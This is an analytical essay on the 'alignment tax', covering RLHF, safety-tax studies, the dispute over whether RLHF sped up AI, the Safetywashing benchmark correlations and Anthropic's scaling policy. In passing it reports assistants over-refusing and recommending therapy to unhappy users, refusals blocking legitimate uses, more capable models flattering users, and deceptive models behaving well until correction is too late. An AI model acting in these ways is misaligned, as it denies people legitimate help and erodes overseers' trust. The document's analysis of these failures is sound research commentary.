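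The larger drawback was a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is an easy way to be harmless, so the assistants learned to refuse long before they learned to be helpful. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by training on more requests for help. They still concluded that developers had "little reason to deploy" models without alignment training.

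### Reasoning models

All these models are small and weak by the standards of 2026. Many current systems are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers usually train them on mathematics and programming problems whose results a computer can check.

In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang and colleagues studied models trained first to reason and then to be safe. The first stage improved reasoning but made the model less safe. The second made it safe again but reduced its reasoning ability somewhat. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that, of the two sets of safety examples the team used, the one that made the model safer also did more damage to its general abilities.

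*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several later attempts to reduce this tax. Some teams filter examples of safe reasoning taken from an existing reasoning model. One uses shorter passages of safe reasoning, and another freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning before safety training starts. For ordinary chat models, researchers had earlier tried merging models, for example by averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF. According to the 2025 survey, methods like these reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

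The survey also defines a safety tax as something safety training will "inevitably" impose, which assumes an answer that should come from experiments. *SAVeR²* (November 2026), which proposes another training method, has a better definition. It subtracts the reasoning score before safety training from the score afterwards and counts only a drop as a tax, so a method can have no tax.

Alignment training can also make a model's answers less varied. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured this by asking models the same question ten times. For the aligned version of Qwen3-14B, a Chinese open model, all ten answers meant the same thing on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1.0% for the version without alignment training. This matters because a common way to estimate a model's confidence is to check whether its repeated answers agree, and a model that always gives the same answer will look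 certain even when it is wrong. But the tax varied a lot between models. An aligned Mistral model gave uniform answers on only 1.0% of questions, so alignment training does not necessarily have this effect.

*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) measures how strengthening one of a model's values changes its others. Across four models, training or prompting that strengthened the chosen value by similar amounts had very different effects on the rest. A company could therefore achieve the change it wanted without noticing that it had also made the model, for example, less respectful of tradition.

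*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) describes the tax as the result of design choices and argues that developers can reduce it with better data, a different architecture or wider models, which use more numbers to represent each piece of text. In five older families of open models, some test scores had fallen as others rose, but when divided by model width, the scores rose and fell together. This is weak evidence, because dividing both sets of scores by width shrinks them both as width grows, which can make unrelated scores look related.

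### The geometry of the tax

In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tried to answer the partly mathematical question of whether a tax is unavoidable. At each stage of its processing, a language model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model safer and moving it in another makes it more capable. Because of the drift penalty, alignment training can move the point by at most a distance B.

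If α is the angle between the two directions, ΔC is the change in capability and ΔS is the gain in safety, the best available trade-off is:

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

With B set to 1, the largest possible gain in safety is also 1, and three angles give these results:

| Angle between safety and capability | Most safety available with capability unchanged | Capability change at maximum safety |
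|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.50 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.50 |

At 90° the two directions are independent, so making the model as safe as possible doesn't change its capability. At 60° they partly agree, so making the model as safe as possible also makes it more capable. Of the three angles, only 120° produces a tax, and a developer can still get 87% of the possible safety there without giving up any capability. Accepting a capability loss of 0.2 raises the safety gain to about 0.95, since (−0.2 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.98) = 0.95. Gaining the last 0.05 means losing another 0.3 of capability. If real models behave like this, developers can get most of the safety with little loss of capability, but the final part requires a large loss, which is bad news for anyone who worries mainly about rare, catastrophic failures.

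Young summarises the trade-off with a "tax rate", the square of cos α. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the rate is 0.25 at both 60°, where safety and capability rise together, and 120°, where one falls as the other rises. Young also calls the trade-off "unavoidable" at 0°, but the formula there reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, and the tax is unavoidable at 180° instead.

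The theory also predicts how the tax changes with size. Some capabilities overlap with safety because of what they are, and a larger model will not separate them. Others overlap only because the model has to pack many features into too few dimensions. If 100 capabilities are unrelated to safety, this crowding adds about 0.1 to the tax rate in a model with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. (If the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions, size does not help.)

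This would explain why Bai and colleagues found a tax only in small models, but the unfamiliar examples those models learned from would also explain it. Young does not count earlier results as evidence for the theory, because many other theories fit them too. A better test would be to plot the tax on each task against model size and see which taxes shrink.

The formula depends on treating safety as a direction inside the model. That is plausible for refusals, which other researchers have traced to roughly a single direction, but it is much less clear that a direction could represent whether a system far more capable than people shares their goals.

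### Why the results differ

InstructGPT's alignment tax depended heavily on how it was measured. It had a large bonus by the contractors' preferences and a small tax by public tests, and its developers had not trained it to refuse harmful requests. Public tests also miss how refusals make a model less useful, because their questions, on subjects such as French grammar or Python, do not look dangerous. A model could refuse to answer thousands of nurses' questions about overdoses without lowering its score on these tests. Leike acknowledged that the preference figures also left out content restrictions, which might carry a tax of their own.

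The measured alignment tax also depends on the baseline model. GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so alignment training could offset some of its damage to performance by teaching the model to do so. A modern reasoning model already follows instructions, so safety training has less to improve and any damage is more likely to show up as a net loss. This probably explains much of why experiments found alignment bonuses in 2022 and taxes in 2025, though the safety methods and tests also changed.

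None of these figures tests Yudkowsky's claim, which was about the time needed to align an AI so powerful that its builders must avoid any serious mistake. Leike called his own estimate of the time tax flawed for a related reason. He argued that once models do work that people struggle to check, RLHF as OpenAI practised it will no longer be enough, and developers will need methods that did not exist in 2022. He added that if alignment could not keep up, the world might have to slow or pause AI progress, which would be very hard to coordinate.

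### Whether a low tax helped RLHF spread

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that companies might not adopt an alignment method with a high tax, and called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". They also used the computing figures to argue that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. That argument would probably appeal to a company that had just paid for GPT-3. Bai and colleagues noted that people often ask whether alignment training compromises capabilities, and answered with "an almost-categorical no".

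A simpler explanation is that RLHF made better products. According to Leike, most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to original models of similar size. A company can sell the version its customers prefer without a theory of alignment taxes, and if they like it enough, it can do so even if the tax is substantial.

The evidence mostly supports the simpler explanation. Customers were already using OpenAI's models when it published the figures, so the published figures cannot explain its decision to release them, although staff may have seen early versions. OpenAI also released the models even though the tax on translation and reading comprehension remained. LaMDA's developers at Google also used human judgements to make a chatbot more helpful and safer but, as Bai and colleagues pointed out, they did not examine whether this imposed a tax. The usefulness that made RLHF attractive later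 led critics to blame it for speeding up the AI race, and led AE Studio to promote a "negative alignment tax" to governments.

The tax framing probably had more influence on how companies used RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues looked for performance losses on tests that few of their customers cared about. They reduced those losses by mixing web text into the training, because they did not want to give anyone a reason to prefer unaligned models. A product team might have fixed the same losses eventually, but it would have had less reason to look for them.

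Refusals are a better test of the framing because they can make a product worse for the person using it. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. Leike offered this as an example of a performance tax but cautioned that the products differed in other ways.

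## The dispute over whether alignment research sped up AI

OpenAI's researchers had called the low cost of RLHF good news because it gave companies little reason to avoid alignment. But after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some people who worried about advanced AI argued that a technique invented for safety had made language models pleasant enough to sell, and so started a race to build more powerful ones.

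### From a safety project to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 for safety reasons, which he explained in January 2023 in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a defence of that work. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a system's actions, perhaps with help from other AI, and train it towards the ones they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a deceptive system might behave well until it was too late to correct. He meant RLHF as groundwork for better methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a human judge.

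According to *What just happened?*, a later essay by a researcher who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, ChatGPT used techniques from InstructGPT and much of the code from WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, persuaded several alignment researchers to join the project by arguing that a model with access to sources would be more honest. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT as "WebGPT minus the Web".

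So people who cared about safety did build much of ChatGPT. Whether they sped up AI depends on what would have happened without them.

### The $10 billion estimate

Christiano argued in his post that RLHF had sped up AI very little. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that he was "very confused" by this claim, coming so soon after ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he called approximately the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

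That last claim was wrong, because OpenAI had improved the underlying model considerably since GPT-3. Christiano also thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a free, convenient assistant for the public, whereas earlier models were mainly tools for developers. People had not noticed how good language models had become, and he expected them to find out by GPT-4's release at the latest.

The two then found that they disagreed less than they had thought. Habryka was counting everything that large technology companies spend on AI internally, and put total investment for 2023 at $200–500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2–5% of that, which Christiano said he could probably accept. Based on the added investment, Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka's estimate was 8–16 weeks, partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted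 was aimed more directly at human-level AI than most AI spending. He was more worried about the number of companies in the race, and considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the labs that had been leading it.

These are guesses about ChatGPT's effect, and RLHF was responsible for only part of that effect. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which by his figures would be at least four to eight weeks of acceleration. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI, on both RLHF and early language models, had sped up AI by perhaps a few days.

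Neither man's figures can be checked against the boom that followed. According to *What just happened?*, AI investment accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Someone who thinks ChatGPT started the boom will conclude that Habryka's estimate was far too low, but if a boom was coming anyway, ChatGPT only affected when it started.

### Christiano's defence, step by step

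Christiano's first argument was that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought a company could get nearly the same result by training a model to imitate good conversations. A week later, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, faster than any consumer application before it. This growth shows that a good chatbot is valuable, but not how much RLHF contributed.

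The direct evidence on RLHF is mixed. In 2022, OpenAI released a model trained to imitate good answers, then one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only a modest difference between them. *What just happened?* cites contrary evidence that contractors preferred a small InstructGPT to a model 100 times its size, and describes the larger model as trained by imitation. But the larger model was the original GPT-3, so the result measures the combined effect of imitation and reinforcement learning.

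The essay's other example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which produced hostile and erratic replies in February 2023. Habryka had also cited Sydney as a chatbot without RLHF. But the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was an outsider's guess, and Christiano thought the company had simply trained the model badly.

Better evidence comes from DeepMind, which used RLHF to build a chatbot called Sparrow. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had doubted that the method would work, but he later said, in a passage the essay quotes, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Some researchers also saw the commercial appeal early. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post written soon after InstructGPT came out, recommended the work even to "purely capabilities focused folks" because a much smaller model could now do the same job. Christiano was probably right that RLHF added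 little to what models knew, but he seems to have underrated how much it helped companies release them to the public.

His second argument was that somebody else would have developed RLHF. He pointed to Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning who, he thought, would have tried it on language models anyway. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Habryka added that no lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. He did not count Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind is not an independent case either, because Geoffrey Irving, who led the work on Sparrow, had previously worked on RLHF at OpenAI. However, Google's LaMDA team had used human judgements to improve a chatbot without reinforcement learning, so a rougher substitute was already available.

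RLHF would almost certainly have arrived eventually, as Christiano said. But if others would soon have done the work, its benefits for safety were small too, and he can claim less credit for them. When a commenter raised this, Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot. That is a good answer, but by the same reasoning, the harm from RLHF arriving sooner also matters a lot.

Christiano also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so their side effects must be small. In another discussion, he estimated that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1%, while an extra tenth working on capabilities might speed it up by 3%.

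A few safety researchers had enormous influence on AI progress, so headcounts are a poor measure of the community's effect. *What just happened?* describes how Dario Amodei led the push from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because he thought safety research needed stronger models. Geoffrey Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he persuaded colleagues to take language models seriously and helped start Gopher, its first large one. Paul Christiano granted that the best case against safety researchers was their role in training language models. He did not count this as a side effect of safety research, because the people involved had deliberately set out to advance capabilities. That distinction is fair to RLHF, but it doesn't answer much of the criticism of the safety community, because members of that community did the capabilities work.

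Fourth, he argued that if alignment researchers avoided all useful work, they would lack the engineering experience to put a better alignment method into practice. He also argued that outsiders would not take warnings about RLHF's limits seriously until somebody had tried it. This is the strongest part of the defence, but it depends on the better methods arriving. *What just happened?* says that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came", and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the judging to AI. One could count that as progress, since Christiano had always expected AI to help people judge, but *What just happened?* argues that Anthropic does it too haphazardly to know whether its models are deceiving it.

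Christiano himself raised a better objection. He had expected methods like debate to work on models about a hundredth the size of those the methods turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent the time on approaches that suited small models.

Finally, Christiano argued that delay can backfire by creating an overhang, a gap between what AI could do and what people have noticed or paid for. Without RLHF, he argued, people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest in a rush. *What just happened?* replies that safety researchers used this argument to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would stay scarce. Computer chips were the most plausible scarce resource. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the essay's author that faster progress would reduce a chip overhang, but the author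 later learned that Altman was planning to raise huge sums for chip factories. The overhang argument is hard to refute because one can always imagine a later and more sudden boom, and for the same reason it should not carry much weight.

### Rules for choosing research

A capability externality is a capability gain that safety research produces as a side effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika had advised cautious researchers to avoid such gains altogether, and someone defended this advice in an online debate with Christiano. The defender agreed that what ultimately matters is how much safety improves relative to capabilities, but argued that researchers need a stricter rule than "do whatever seems best on balance" because they are uncertain, face competition and like to think well of their own projects. On this view, they should aim for almost no effect on general capability, which they can measure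 by, for example, checking whether a safety method raises accuracy on a standard image recognition test.

Christiano objected that this would rule out most safety work worth doing. Companies hesitate to use AI because it is unreliable and makes false statements, so fixing those problems makes AI more valuable. The defender replied that a product can become more valuable without becoming more intelligent, and that the extra sales speed up AI far less than direct work on capabilities.

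Christiano preferred to weigh the two effects, using roughly this formula:

value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration

X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. Suppose one project produces one unit of safety and no acceleration, while another produces ten units of safety and one of acceleration. The first is worth 1 and the second is worth 10 − X, so the second is better if X is less than 9. Christiano thought advocates of the strict rule had never produced believable estimates to justify an X above 9. The advocates worried that researchers estimating X for their own projects would choose a low value.

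Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2022 that researchers ask which work can wait. If part of alignment takes 25 years however many people work on it, and human-level AI is 26 years away, a project that brings AI two years closer is fatal, even if it finishes all the other alignment work. On this view, early RLHF looks like a mistake, since companies could have done the engineering later. Christiano similarly thought safety researchers should not build larger models just to study the models' problems sooner, and he found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for doing so unpersuasive.

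### Publishing and working at AI companies

The choice of rule affects what researchers publish. OpenAI accepted that safety and usefulness overlap, and described InstructGPT's training in detail in early 2022, well before it released ChatGPT. MIRI, by contrast, had decided in 2018 to keep most new research private by default, so the worry about publication predates ChatGPT.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a harder case. The defender of the strict rule considered it reliably beneficial and knew of no leading model that it had made more accurate. But another participant cited a 2022 paper on a new kind of language model, whose designers had used a test inspired by interpretability research. Discoveries about how models work can help people build better ones, and researchers cannot easily predict which discoveries will. By the spring of 2023, forum users were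 writing separate posts about "dual-use" alignment research and whether to publish it.

Anthropic compromised by publishing its methods but holding back the product. It had a chatbot much like ChatGPT well before November 2022 and used it only for research. Christiano called this a reasonable model for other companies, because he thought critics should object to deliberate hype rather than to research that makes products better. *What just happened?* also credits Anthropic for the delay, though it is otherwise harsh about the company. But Anthropic's restraint could not prevent a race once a competitor released its own chatbot.

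The rules also lead to different career advice. Anyone who accepts some overlap can in good conscience do alignment research at an AI company, while the strict rule makes most such jobs suspect. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen suggests asking whether one's work makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere, especially in governance and defence. He fears that many people doing alignment work at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely. *What just happened?* advises people to choose as if many others would copy them, which would make them less likely to join an unethical company with the aim of limiting its harm. It compares such plans to investing in a bubble and promising to sell before it bursts.

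It is unclear how many people followed this advice, though most of the grant-funded researchers in AE Studio's survey rejected the strict rule.

### Which safety tests measure capability

In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to settle part of the argument with data. They examined whether a model's score on a safety test mostly reflects its general capability. If it does, a company can train a bigger model and advertise its higher score as progress on safety.

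They first collected chat models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation between the models, so they used it as a general capability score. One of the weakest models, with half a billion parameters, scored −7.56, and one of the strongest scored 4.85.

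Finally, they compared the capability ranking of 26 chat models with the models' ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety test, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
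| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ Ambiguous | −0.37 |
| Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
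| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and by that standard the first four safety tests also measure capability. Models' moral knowledge improved with capability, but their behaviour often did not, and more capable models flattered users more. As an example of the practice it warns about, *Safetywashing* cites Google DeepMind, which had reported results from an unambiguous version of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure. That version closely tracked capability and had been included in BBQ only for comparison.

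The results support Hendrycks's side on one point, which is that intuition is a poor guide to which safety work is separate from capabilities. But the method has several weaknesses:

- It compares different models, whereas a safety researcher usually wants to know whether a technique improves one model. The study itself acknowledges this for the Brier score, a measure of how well a model's confidence matches its results. Across models, the Brier score mostly reflects accuracy, but it can still show which of two techniques makes the same model better calibrated. The same could be true of other tests with high correlations.
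- A low correlation does not make a test good, as the study also says. A test that measured nothing would have a correlation near zero.
- With only 26 models, many of them from the same families, the figures are imprecise. A correlation of 0.33 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the study's cut-off of 0.4 for a "low" correlation separates tests that may not really differ.

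*Safetywashing* and Christiano also disagree about what safety research is for. *Safetywashing* argues that it should improve models in ways that ordinary progress will not, so a problem that larger models solve by themselves is a poor target. Christiano would reply that somebody still has to solve it, and that the field learns by solving real problems. The study's figures cannot show which view is right.

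The correlations may not hold for today's reasoning models, but the broader worry remains. *What just happened?* predicts that methods for grading work that people struggle to check will be the next major source of capability gains. It makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's efforts to automate alignment research, since an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. The essay gives up on "alignment research" as a label worth promoting.

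### Alignment as product development

Critics outside the safety community made a related charge without assuming that superintelligence was close. In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023), Jessica Dai, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, called much alignment work "product development in disguise". She wrote that RLHF closely resembles a focus group, because a company shows people two answers, asks which they like better, and changes the product accordingly. She found it "a bit too coincidental" that the main directions in alignment research were so well suited to building things people would pay for.

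Dai also argued that these methods change how a chatbot sounds more than what the model has learned. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, both invented a shy, diligent girl called Mei whose parents expected high achievement. The descriptions contained no slurs but still relied on a stereotype. Some of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude had the same weakness. They favored whichever answer "implies" that the AI wants only good for humanity, and a model can learn to give that impression without having the desire.

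The best answer to Dai is that the research began years before OpenAI had a chatbot product. Christiano proposed learning from human judgements in 2015, and the early experiments taught simple behaviours in toy environments. The overlap with product development is also less of a coincidence than it looks, because fixing a model that ignores its user's wishes improves both its alignment and the product. Dai did not want the companies to stop. She accepted that they might manage to build products and prevent disasters, but doubted that their incentives would lead them to do both.

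This answer defends the origins of RLHF better than it defends what companies later did with it. A fairer test of those companies is whether they also work on failures that customers would not notice. Christiano would probably agree, since he wrote that improving RLHF does not automatically count as alignment. He wanted more research on rare but disastrous mistakes, on models that have information they leave out of their answers, and on small experiments that deliberately produce deception in models, little of which makes a chatbot more pleasant to use.

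Nielsen thinks that such work would not be enough even if it succeeded. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety", because companies will pay for much of it to sell their products. But he thinks the greatest danger is the power that advanced AI gives to whoever controls it, including armies and terrorists who can remove its safeguards. The market does not pay for protection against this danger, and alignment research brings the danger closer by making AI easier to sell. Christiano's defence concerns how much RLHF sped up AI, so it does not address Nielsen's doubt that controlling AI would make people safe. Nielsen's argument is weaker if AI that nobody controls is the more immediate danger, because without alignment, better governance would then come too late.

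## Anthropic and the claim that safety can win a market

Anthropic's founders were more confident than Nielsen that the market could supply safety. They argued that a company known for caution could attract enough talent and money to stay at the front of the field, and that its rivals would then copy its precautions. Anthropic has since become one of the most valuable companies in the world, but there is little evidence that its caution is the reason, and in early 2026 it weakened its most demanding promise.

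### The founding argument

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Fortune reported that they had left OpenAI partly because they thought it was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Their case for starting another AI company begins with the claim that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable of the day. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that the worst problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models, as Christiano had found with debate. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, researchers will probably need large models to prove it.

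Part of the argument is that frontier models need money, though this was less prominent at first. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one reader asked why the company had released its chatbot, Claude, to the public, since that seemed only to intensify the race. The reader wrote that if the purpose was to fund safety research, Anthropic should say so. *The Checklist*, a plan by an Anthropic researcher, is more direct about the dependence, warning that safety work will suffer if the company cannot get enough computing power. The AI blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, a sum no charity could pay.

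The rest of the argument is what Amodei calls the "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes several ways a careful company can influence the others. Competitors can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have a reason to match its responsible practices because those practices attract talented people. Its published analyses of risk also help the public oversee the whole industry. Amodei adds that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

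This argument accepts the tax framing's premise that safety work burdens a company, but adds that it attracts recruits and customers who value safety, that these gains make up for the burden, and that companies that neglect safety lose those people. In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that its plan carried risks. It described "a difficult trade-off", because safety research on frontier models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems.

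### Recruitment

Amodei's main evidence for the race to the top comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice at the company. Whenever such a candidate accepts an offer, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

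This could well work, because few people know how to train frontier models, and a company that loses several of them for the same reason will probably notice. But Amodei does not name a practice or a company in this account, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. A rival could also respond by offering more money.

Independent figures show that people want to work at Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, later found that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, more than to any other company (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). OODA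 Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives more SignalFire figures.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New staff still there after two years (SignalFire, 2025) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Engineers hired for each one lost (SignalFire, in OODA Loop) | 2.68 | 2.18 | 1.17 (all of Google) | 2.07 |
| Researchers and advanced engineers hired for each one lost (Zeki, in Nolan) | 22 (2025) | 5.7 (2025) | about 2 (mid-2026) | 3 (2025) |

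Zeki's 22 to 1 is the most striking figure, but fast growth raises any company's hiring ratio. According to Zeki, technical staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. If all three lost 10% of their staff each year, growing at those rates would require Anthropic to hire about 16 people for each one it lost, OpenAI 11 and DeepMind 4. Growth therefore explains much but not all of Anthropic's lead, because its actual ratio is almost four times OpenAI's. Retention is a better measure of whether people like working somewhere, and Anthropic's retention rate was only two percentage points higher than DeepMind's.

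These figures do not explain why people moved. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to researchers' autonomy, flexible working and engineers' fondness for Claude. The current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan blamed departures on low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, large cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public, and did not cite safety as a reason.

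One source, SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), calls Anthropic's mission the main reason people join and stay, and reports that 88% of technical candidates accepted the company's offers. But SignalFire wrote the article with an Anthropic recruiter, who had an interest in this explanation. Anthropic also interviews every candidate for fit with its mission and turns away people who do not share it, so those who receive offers are unusually likely to accept them and to mention the mission if asked.

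If safety does attract recruits, this may also have a downside for everyone else. An engineer who leaves OpenAI because Anthropic is more careful can no longer argue for caution inside OpenAI. The race to the top works only if losing such people puts more pressure on a company than they would have applied by staying.

### Which practices spread

Published safety frameworks are the strongest evidence of Anthropic's influence. In September 2023 the company released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before building or releasing more dangerous models. It was the first company to publish such a policy, and Amodei said it hoped others would follow, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks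 too, and in September 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, requiring large developers to publish them.

The order fits Amodei's account, but governments were also pressing companies to set out safety policies. Britain had asked leading AI companies to do so before its November 2023 summit, so OpenAI would have had a reason to write a framework even if Anthropic had not. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could explain why the frameworks look alike. Competition may have made OpenAI act sooner, but most of the companies at Seoul were not trying to hire the same few hundred researchers, so their promise to governments more likely explains their frameworks.

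Regulation and the race to the top partly overlap as explanations, however. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 and argued for a stronger version. A company that already follows a practice can show legislators that it is workable, and has less to lose if they require it of everyone.

Anthropic has a weaker claim to have started the other practices. It trained Claude on a written "constitution", a list of principles that the model used to criticise and revise its own answers, and described the method in December 2022. In May 2024, OpenAI published its own document on how its models should behave. But three months before Anthropic's paper, DeepMind had described training its chatbot Sparrow to follow a list of written rules. Anthropic's interpretability team wasn't the first either, since Chris Olah led one at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic.

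Publishing did help particular interpretability methods to spread. In October 2023, Anthropic showed that a sparse autoencoder could pick out recognisable concepts inside a small language model, and by the following summer OpenAI and DeepMind had both applied the technique to larger ones. These methods are an easy test of the race to the top, because rivals can adopt them without slowing down or turning away customers.

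Amodei has made a fairly modest version of the claim. In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed as *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic had often, but not always, caused other companies to follow it, and that it sometimes followed them.

### The scaling policy

The first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and to resume only once the safeguards were adequate. The promise was a useful example to rivals because Anthropic made it without waiting for anyone else. In the interview, Amodei said, "fingers crossed, I think our commitments have held up pretty well."

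According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, the third version of the policy, in early 2026, dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not provide enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his criticisms. Calvin also objected to a separate "frontier compliance framework", which contained no binding rules on how Anthropic used its models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

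Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies for the competition they now cited as a reason to keep going. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026), he argued that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

The change is strong evidence against the more ambitious form of the race to the top. Companies copied the practice of publishing a framework, which is easy to do. A company that promises to stop even if its rivals continue could lose its place at the frontier, and Anthropic did not keep its promise long enough to find out whether rivals would match it. OpenAI had already moved in the same direction in April 2025, when it said it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

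Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a company can reverse a voluntary decision at any time, so rivals and regulators cannot rely on it as they could on a firm rule.

### Does a careful leader speed up the race?

Amodei concedes part of the most serious objection. He writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, which can do more to pull others upward, "but being ahead also accelerates the field."

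Anthropic has shifted towards leading AI development. At first it held Claude back until the gap with publicly available systems had narrowed. By October 2026, Calvin's complaints included its deals for $500 billion of computing power, its in-house chip team, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share prospectus that speeding up AI research in this way was its core business plan. Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

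Amodei replied to Calvin that the chips, computing deals and research spending were ordinary business and predated his call for the industry to slow down. He also called the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier, but he accepts that they still work to some extent for a company that is not leading. The case for being first rather than, say, third therefore depends on whether the extra influence Anthropic gains is worth the extra acceleration, and nobody has measured the influence or the acceleration.

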